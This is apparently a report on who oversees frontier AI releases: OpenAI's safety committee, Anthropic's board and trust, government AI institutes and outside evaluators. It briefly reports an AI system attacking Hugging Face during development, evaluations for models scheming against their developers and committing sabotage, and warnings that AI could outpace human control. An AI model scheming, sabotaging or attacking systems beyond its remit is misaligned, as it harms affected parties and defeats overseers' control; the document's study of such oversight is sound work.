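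When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. The agreements require decisions on safety and security to come before financial considerations. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and see what it receives about AI safety, but he has no seat on it. A scholar whom Fortune interviewed doubted that these terms constrain the directors more than the rules in force during OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments "could be a really big deal" if board members take them seriously, but could also turn out to be just words.

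Christiano adds expertise where the committee had the least. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later evaluated frontier models for the US government, which he still advises, with recusals. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that he does not think the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

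But he won't vote on the company's board either. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the charity and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation specified that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Both of the committee's machine-learning experts can therefore listen when the company's directors discuss a launch, but they can vote only on the charity's board and in the committee.

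The committee's work, as Kolter describes it, includes subjects outside its members' expertise. He listed AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text, the protection of model weights, help with designing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He and Christiano can question the evaluators about agents, and Nakasone knows how capable attackers try to steal secrets. Nobody on the committee has a professional background in biology or mental health, so it depends entirely on what others tell it about those two subjects. By the time of the interview, a California couple had already sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son, who had talked with ChatGPT at length.

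### Anthropic's board and its empty seat

Until Anthropic goes public, ordinary shareholders elect two of its seven directors, holders of voting preferred shares elect one, and the Trust elects four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, works this out from the company's certificate of incorporation. Ordinary shareholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Razavi holds the preferred shareholders' seat. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold three of the Trust's seats. The fourth became empty when Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May 2026, and it was still empty on 7 October.

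Anthropic's board has one empty seat, which could determine whether it stops a release. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" board members, a count that includes empty seats. For now, the Trust's three directors face three others, and the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the Trust's directors all wanted to stop a release and the other three did not, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote would let it go ahead. Filling the empty seat with someone who sided with the Trust's directors would reverse that result.

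He is also the only board member with machine-learning expertise, so none of the directors who are supposed to check management has trained or tested a model. Narasimhan may be the best placed of them to question a technical report. He ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive, so he should recognise a trial too small to rule out a dangerous effect, though he would be less help with elicitation.

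Compared with the board, the two people who decide, Dario Amodei and Kaplan, are well qualified in one field but have limited expertise in the others. Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is a physicist who did influential work on how models improve with scale. Both can read an evaluation critically. Both also co-founded the company whose product they are judging, so the people at Anthropic with the most relevant technical knowledge have the largest stake in a release.

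### The Long-Term Benefit Trust then and now

Anthropic set up the Trust to give its directors someone to answer to besides investors. Trustees hold no shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the S-1, notes that they elect and remove the majority of the directors and advise the company's leaders, but have no authority over strategy or daily management. The company must also tell them in advance about certain actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

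Anthropic announced the founding trustees in 2023. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history in defence; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Shah; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Christiano. Only Shah is still a trustee. Judged by professional work, only Christiano had machine-learning expertise, and none of the four trustees in post in October 2026 has it. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, gained Christiano and went from one machine-learning expert to two.

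The Trust has also lost its lawyer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had filled one of two open seats and that Cuéllar's was still vacant.

In the S-1, Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The company used the same list in 2023, but it fits the present trustees less well because none of the four has worked in AI safety. The other three fields are easy to match. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Shah has spent his career in global health and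 was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

Stubbs comes closest to having machine-learning expertise. He advised Harvard's largest faculty on generative AI until shortly before his appointment. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped staff and students get access to leading models, including Claude, and helped write guidance on using them. He uses AI tools daily in his own research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question. The table leaves his machine-learning column blank because this work involves using AI, not building or testing it.

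That coding is a little harsh on Stubbs. He took part in the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which rested on faint differences in the brightness of distant exploding stars. People who do that work get used to asking whether an instrument could have missed a real effect or produced a false one. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, whose members have to understand specialisms other than their own. If any current trustee could acquire enough interactional expertise to question Anthropic's evaluators, he is the obvious candidate. That would take time, and trustees serve one-year terms, though the other trustees can presumably re-elect him.

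### Is it a safety body?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The coding supports this view, since all four trustees have run something substantial but none has worked on making models safe.

Anthropic has explained its choice of trustees in its announcements of new appointments. When it appointed Cuéllar, it argued that transformative AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole, as well as technology and business. It described Fontaine's appointment as a response to the growing connection between AI and geopolitical risk. It hoped Bernanke would help it foresee how advanced AI will affect workers and economies, and said it chooses trustees for expertise "across a wide range of areas".

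There are good reasons to choose trustees who are not machine-learning researchers. The trustees choose directors rather than grade evaluations, and a former head of a central bank probably knows more than an alignment researcher about which people stay independent under pressure. If Weinberg was right, a panel of machine-learning researchers would also have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

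The trouble is that some of the work Anthropic expected the Trust to do requires trustees to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. In 2023, for example, it wrote that the Trust could ensure that leaders have reasons to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against nation states, when they might prefer to be first to market. Using the Trust's right to ask for an external review takes the same skill, since a trustee who can't see what is odd about a risk report won't know when to ask.

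The Trust's breadth would be less of a drawback if it appointed technical people to the board. The three sitting directors it chose come from entertainment, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals. Each may be an excellent director, but the trustees and their appointees now lack the same technical expertise, which either of the two vacancies could be used to add. A technical adviser who worked for the trustees rather than management would also help. Mowshowitz is right about what kind of body the Trust is, but whether that is a defect depends on who fills the two seats.

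### The founders' votes

The listing would also give Anthropic's co-founders power over the board. Just before completing the offering, Anthropic would issue a single Class F share to a company they own. That share would carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders would split the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they bought. The October filing is preliminary and does not set a price or date.

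Seven co-founders would control the share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is outside the group. If most of the seven cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

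The founders can't use the share to choose a majority of the board, since four seats belong to the Trust. But Mowshowitz read the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees, who will hold a special class of voting share, join them. The original design included similar "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The certificate of incorporation in force in early October contained no such override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that point.

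Most of Anthropic's seven founders are machine-learning researchers. Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, Olah helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Kaplan and McCandlish worked on how performance grows with computing power. An oversight body made up of these founders would be the most technically expert one in the industry, but they are the people it would oversee. Anthropic has plenty of machine-learning expertise near the top, but independent people hold very little of it.

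### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers leave release decisions to internal groups of executives and staff. Google DeepMind gives the most detail. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, a model that reaches a capability threshold can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the case for its safety adequate. The company named three such bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In April 2025 it added that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a machine-learning researcher, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company did not publish full lists of members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three includes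 a virologist.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff send them the test results with a recommendation and an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's framework from the same month describes reviewers from several disciplines and a leadership team that can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more protections. Neither document identifies these people, and because Microsoft's executives can delegate the decision, a list of their names would not establish who decided.

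xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In the framework it published in 2025, it planned to make named staff members responsible for particular risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it kept the names to itself. Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta each hold most of their company's votes, so a director who opposed a release could not count on keeping the seat.

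These companies may well have better specialists internally than OpenAI's committee has. Google employs biologists, and Microsoft has one of the largest security operations in the world. Secrecy about membership is not evidence of competence or incompetence, but it prevents outsiders from noticing gaps in expertise, whereas anyone can now see that Anthropic's Trust has no one from AI safety.

### The people who brief the deciders

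What a committee can learn from the people who brief it depends on who they are and what they are willing to tell it. At OpenAI, company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams and reports on how models behave after release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results before they reach the company's leaders. From November 2026, staff from outside evaluators also work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

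The weakness of this arrangement is that management, which wants to launch the model, also gives the main briefing. A committee member with machine-learning expertise can make up for some of this by asking for the raw results. OpenAI's committee has no expert in biology or mental health, so members may not notice when information on those subjects is missing. Calvin was optimistic about Kolter's committee, but he wanted to see whether it was "actually able to hire staff". Its own staff could check management's summary against the evidence.

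Two disputes in 2026 concerned the people the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). At the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

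Three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, took their case to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One had worked on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, another had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the third had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are hardly neutral, and outsiders can't verify their account or OpenAI's. But if they are even partly right, the committee has lost more than three employees, because frightened specialists give more guarded briefings and the committee can't know what they left out.

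Before making their case in the letter, Korbak and colleagues introduced themselves and their careers "for those of you who do not know us". Two of the three writers had investigated one of OpenAI's most serious security incidents of the year, yet they could not assume that the people overseeing safety at the company knew who they were. The letter was addressed to three bodies, however, and some of its readers may have known them well.

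## Who works in the government AI institutes?

Governments employ AI specialists partly so that they don't have to rely on what companies choose to tell them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, saying companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Governments have taken different approaches. Britain hired more than a hundred technical staff and gave them no legal power over companies. The European Union passed a law with large fines but, by some accounts, has too few people to enforce it. The United States has a small centre that lost two directors within four months in 2026.

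### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, and does its own safety research. In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

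In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's jobs page was recruiting for several teams. One team covers cyberattacks and autonomous systems, and another covers chemical and biological risks. A human influence team studies how models could sway people's views, an alignment team studies whether models behave as intended, and a red team attacks models and their safeguards. The chemical and biological team was looking for a senior software engineer, because someone has to build the tests that the biologists design.

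The AI Security Institute's results suggest that its staff are good. In one project, it found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and notes that several other national institutes use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations.

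### Hiring outside the usual rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), this is too slow for AI specialists, who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can legally exempt appointments from competition when the needs of the service justify it. For senior posts, a department usually has to ask the Commission for an exemption for each person.

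AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and together they devised "class approvals". The Commission approves a type of role before the institute has found anyone to fill it. The institute can then appoint people without asking again, as long as it meets conditions that include several technical and behavioural interviews for each candidate and regular reports to the Commission. The pilot covered only a few people at first. The Commission later raised the limit and extended the method to other organisations.

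The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* names fifteen people whom AISI appointed under these exceptions between April and October 2025. Seven are software or research engineers. The others include the heads of testing and alignment and a chief information security officer. Pay Band 2 is the civil service's band for directors, so the government was paying some engineers like senior managers. The list leaves out junior staff and anyone whose name the government withheld, so it can't show how many biologists the institute has.

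None of the fifteen has a legal job title. The same list has twelve lawyers on loan from private firms to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. The difference makes sense because a regulator has to defend its decisions when companies challenge them, while an adviser mainly has to be right about the models. But if Parliament ever gave AISI powers over companies, the institute would need legal expertise that it has had little reason to hire.

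All fifteen appointments were for 24 months. Short terms make it easier to attract people who don't want a civil service career, but the institute must keep replacing people who know how particular models failed. Some who leave join the AI companies. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had led a team at AISI.

Pay makes staff harder to keep. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector. The institute's *Sub Team Lead* advertisement offered £105,000 to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance, for someone to lead the red team's work on controlling models that may not behave as intended. The institute can instead offer early access to models from several rival companies, which no single company can match, but only as long as those companies keep granting it.

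### Who runs AISI

The institute's leadership changed almost completely in little more than a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would replace the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had moved to a more senior government post. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had run an AI research laboratory, according to his official profile, *Adam Beaumont*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer in August 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

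The table uses the same test of professional work as before. Governance expertise here includes senior advisory work in government and work on government crisis teams.

| Person | Career | Machine-learning | Security | Domain | Legal | Governance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth (chair) | Technology investor and entrepreneur | | | | | Yes | June 2026 |
| Jade Leung (vice-chair) | Led OpenAI's governance team, adviser to the prime minister | | | | | Yes | Sept 2026 |
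| Henry de Zoete (director) | Political adviser and start-up founder | | | | | Yes | Nov 2026 |
| Nate Burnikell (chief strategy officer) | Civil servant | | | | | Yes | Nov 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving (chief scientist) | Led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes | | | | | June 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield (research director) | Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at Google DeepMind | Yes | | Human cognition | | | June 2026 |

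De Zoete has worked mostly in politics. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, described him as a former special adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also founded Look After My Bills, a consumer start-up. According to his official profile, *Henry De Zoete*, he then advised Sunak on AI, led the work to set up the institute, and helped negotiate the Seoul summit agreements. He presumably knows as well as anyone in government how to get money and attention for the institute, but he has not worked as a researcher.

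Burnikell is harder to classify. *Nate Burnikell*, his official profile, describes work on the government's Covid-19 and Ukraine task forces, followed by several years at the institute, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. His machine-learning column in the table is blank because managing researchers is different from doing research. But he has spent years talking daily with evaluators, which Collins and Evans thought could produce interactional expertise, so he may well be better at questioning a test result than the table suggests.

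Since Beaumont left the directorship, none of the six has had a career in security. Staff below them hold most of the specialist knowledge. According to MATS's *Xander Davies*, the head of the red team is a machine-learning researcher who is also studying for a doctorate at Oxford. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* describes a deputy director who spent almost a decade at the consultancy McKinsey working on health security and pandemic preparedness. The institute also has an advisory board with national security specialists and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It is sensible for a laboratory's director to deal with ministers and companies while its scientists work on models, but it means that the people who speak for the institute mostly rely on others for technical judgement.

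### Expertise without a right of access

AISI can't order a company to let it test a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on gaps in British AI law by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that they will share a model before release, report an incident, or act when the institute's assessment of a model is less favourable than their own. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment.

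This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked leading American AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days, but until then its staff's expertise was of little use for checking the newest models. A power of access in British law might not have solved the problem entirely, because the companies are based in the US and would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments.

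AISI can warn people. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell mainly warned that, if nothing changes, AI could improve more quickly than people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They also cited evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. In another passage, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

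The letter described its writers as "highly uncertain" about both the main warning and how far AI could go in building more capable AI without human involvement. After reading out the passage on AI that builds AI, Burnham added that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript these are his own words, but The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed them to the letter. Burnham may be right, and he had spoken to company leaders as well as to the institute. Even so, within a day of the letter reaching people who could act on it, the public was hearing a firmer forecast than the specialists had made.

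The government responded quickly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that AISI would publish proposals for international standards. The budget had also set aside £500 million, but this has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing. Burnham only asked companies to be open and to work with AISI. The one bill in the announcement concerns the cyber security of essential services and would not give AISI a right to test models.

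### The American centre and the White House

AISI's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, uses a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center evaluates advanced models for ability and safety. Like AISI, it depends on companies' cooperation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the president's executive order asks developers to submit models for voluntary review.

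The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny", which fits its budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre could have more staff if other agencies lend it people. OpenAI, whose models the centre evaluates, has urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

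The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would take over. Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also heads NIST, and in November he was still only the centre's acting director. Someone doing both jobs has little time to learn how to question an evaluation, even if he is a good engineer.

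The centre also has specialists below its leadership. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Bennett Tomlinson*, its lead on data-centre security spent more than a decade breaking into systems for clients, including exercises that imitated attacks by foreign governments. This is the right background for judging whether a company could keep its model weights from a national intelligence service. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, used to evaluate models for the US government. Few of the current staff are publicly known, so outsiders can't judge how well the centre covers fields such as biology.

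By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Withholding findings matters more for an adviser than for a regulator, which can give a company orders based on a secret finding. An adviser's secret findings can influence only the officials who read them, and nobody outside government can check whether those officials listened.

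Those officials now seem to be in the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior members of the centre there, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest partly on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

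The move might give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. A report that supports the president's plans would probably reach decision-makers faster from inside the White House, but an unwelcome one would be easier to suppress, particularly now that the centre doesn't publish.

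The reports would go to the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has no authority in statute, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to lead it. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers who have chaired federal regulators, while Michael and Kupor come from the technology business and venture capital. The four have plenty of legal and governance expertise, but none has made a career of building or testing models, so they need a strong technical centre more than a group of researchers would.

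### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has the powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself and require the company to provide access, including to source code. It can then order the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if its only offence is refusing access.

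Using these powers takes several professions. When the Commission launched the office in May 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists. The number who can test a frontier model is smaller, because the office also promotes AI research and helps businesses adopt the technology. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice thought the office was badly understaffed. The office also needs its lawyers, because a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and a sound evaluation won't help the Commission there if it followed the wrong procedure.

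To fill the technical gap, the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, which gives it access to skills it can't hire. Panel members must be independent of AI providers. This protects the panel's credibility but rules out many of the people who know most about how companies train the latest models. The members also have other jobs, so the panel can't replace a hundred people who test models every day.

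### Japan and South Korea

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten other countries. Britain often helped to set them up. Japan opened its own in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, had been a researcher at IBM and a data executive at an insurance company, so she had both machine-learning expertise and experience at a business that buys AI. That combination is rare among the leaders discussed so far. The institute writes guidance on testing and safety and, like AISI, can't compel companies to do anything.

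South Korea separates expertise from enforcement power more deliberately. Its institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research centre, with Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, as its first head. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the science ministry, which can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. In principle, the ministry can draw on the institute's researchers without making them enforce the law. But the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is a negligible sum for a frontier AI company.

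### A board of chief executives

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board and filled it with people who run companies and governments. The board was to meet once a quarter and advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board* (Morris, 2024) lists among its members the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, as well as the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security and a lawyer, chaired the board.

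Appointing executives made some sense, because the head of an airline knows what happens when a critical system fails and, unlike a visiting researcher, can order changes. A few of the 22 founding members, such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, were also leading researchers. But quarterly meetings leave little time to examine evidence, and the chief executives of AI companies were advising the government on the risks of products they sold. The board had no power over releases. It helped produce a framework of voluntary recommendations in November 2024. Two months later, the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board.

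### Are the best-staffed institutes the weakest?

The next table compares the institutes by expertise and legal power. Its third column includes only what is on the public record, so a field of expertise may be missing simply because the institute hasn't named the people who work in it.

| Institute | Size or money | Expertise on record | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
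|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Machine learning, security, chemical and biological risks, human cognition | No | No |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year | Security, model evaluation | No | No |
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff planned in 2024, for all its tasks | Technology, law, policy, economics | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
| Japan's institute | Small | Machine learning, business | No | No |
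| South Korea's institute | Small | Information security | No, but a ministry can investigate | No, but a ministry can order corrections |

Britain and the EU fit the idea that the best-staffed institutes hold the least power. CAISSI doesn't, because it has little money and no power to compel anyone. There are too few institutes, and their governments differ too much, to conclude that power drives specialists away or that expertise reduces an institute's power.

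Timing explains much of the difference between Britain and the EU. Britain went from no technical staff to more than 100 in under three years by spending money and making exceptions to its recruitment rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. A government that wants to understand AI soon will therefore hire specialists before it legislates. It then risks never legislating, because the specialists' reports give the impression that someone is already in charge.

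One argument for keeping testers weak is that companies may show a friendly adviser early models and embarrassing results that they would hide from an agency able to fine them. AISI's lack of that power probably helps explain why it works closely with the companies. But the 17 days without access are a reason not to rely on the companies' goodwill, which could not protect the institute from pressure by the companies' own government. South Korea's division of labour might keep some of the benefit of a weak tester if its ministry could impose meaningful penalties.

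The Commons committee sensibly wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society accepts, with researchers informing the decision, and Weinberg would have agreed. On that view, AISI doesn't need the power to ban a model, but it needs reliable access to the model, and some other public body needs the power to act on what AISI finds. A legal right of access would now help Britain more than another fifty researchers would. The AI Office already has that right, so it would gain more from the researchers.

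## Who audits AI companies, and what qualifies them?

Since autumn 2026, staff from a few private organisations have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, under contracts rather than by legal right. People call them evaluators, assessors or auditors almost interchangeably, but evaluating and auditing are different jobs. An evaluator measures something, such as how often a model deceives its users, while an auditor checks a claim against an agreed standard, as an accountant does with a company's accounts. Most of these organisations started as evaluators, and AI companies now want some of them to do audits.

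### What the outside evaluators know

| Organisation | Founders | Form and funding | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes, formerly an alignment researcher at OpenAI | Nonprofit; donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project in 2024 | Machine learning |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, a machine-learning researcher | Started on donations in 2023; now also offers monitoring software | Machine learning |
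| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT | Nonprofit | Machine learning |
| Goodfire | Start-up founders Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, and Tom McGrath, formerly of Google DeepMind | Company; venture capital, including a $50 million round in 2025 that Anthropic joined | Machine learning |
| Irregular | Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, formerly of IBM and Google | Company; $80 million from investors, announced in 2025 | Security |
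| SecureBio | Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and others | Nonprofit; donations | Biology |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI | Nonprofit; $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 | Governance |

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the tasks take people. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. In its first year, it had teams for evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and a small governance team (Apollo Research, 2024). In July 2026, it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Goodfire specialises in interpretability, while Transluce studies interpretability, manipulation and child safety.

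Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can hack. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, METR, and Apollo Research as outside testers of its o3 model.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows what a specialist organisation adds. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities got about 22 per cent right on average, while o3 got about 44 per cent when the test came out in 2025. A machine-learning engineer could run the finished test, but only people who have done the laboratory work could write it or notice a bad question.

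AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, doesn't audit anyone. It studies how auditors should work and argues for more auditing.

### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for these assessors. They could use early versions of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI offered to pay all of them regardless of their findings, though some declined payment. Assessors also signed nondisclosure agreements. The sample clauses OpenAI published made an unreleased model's outputs confidential and required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing their research.

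OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, rather than run their own. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm, and few people outside the big developers have the equipment to try that at scale. The reviewers could not have repeated the work, but their comments changed the final procedure.

Reviewing a model's final version before release still misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its public release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A test of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose during development.

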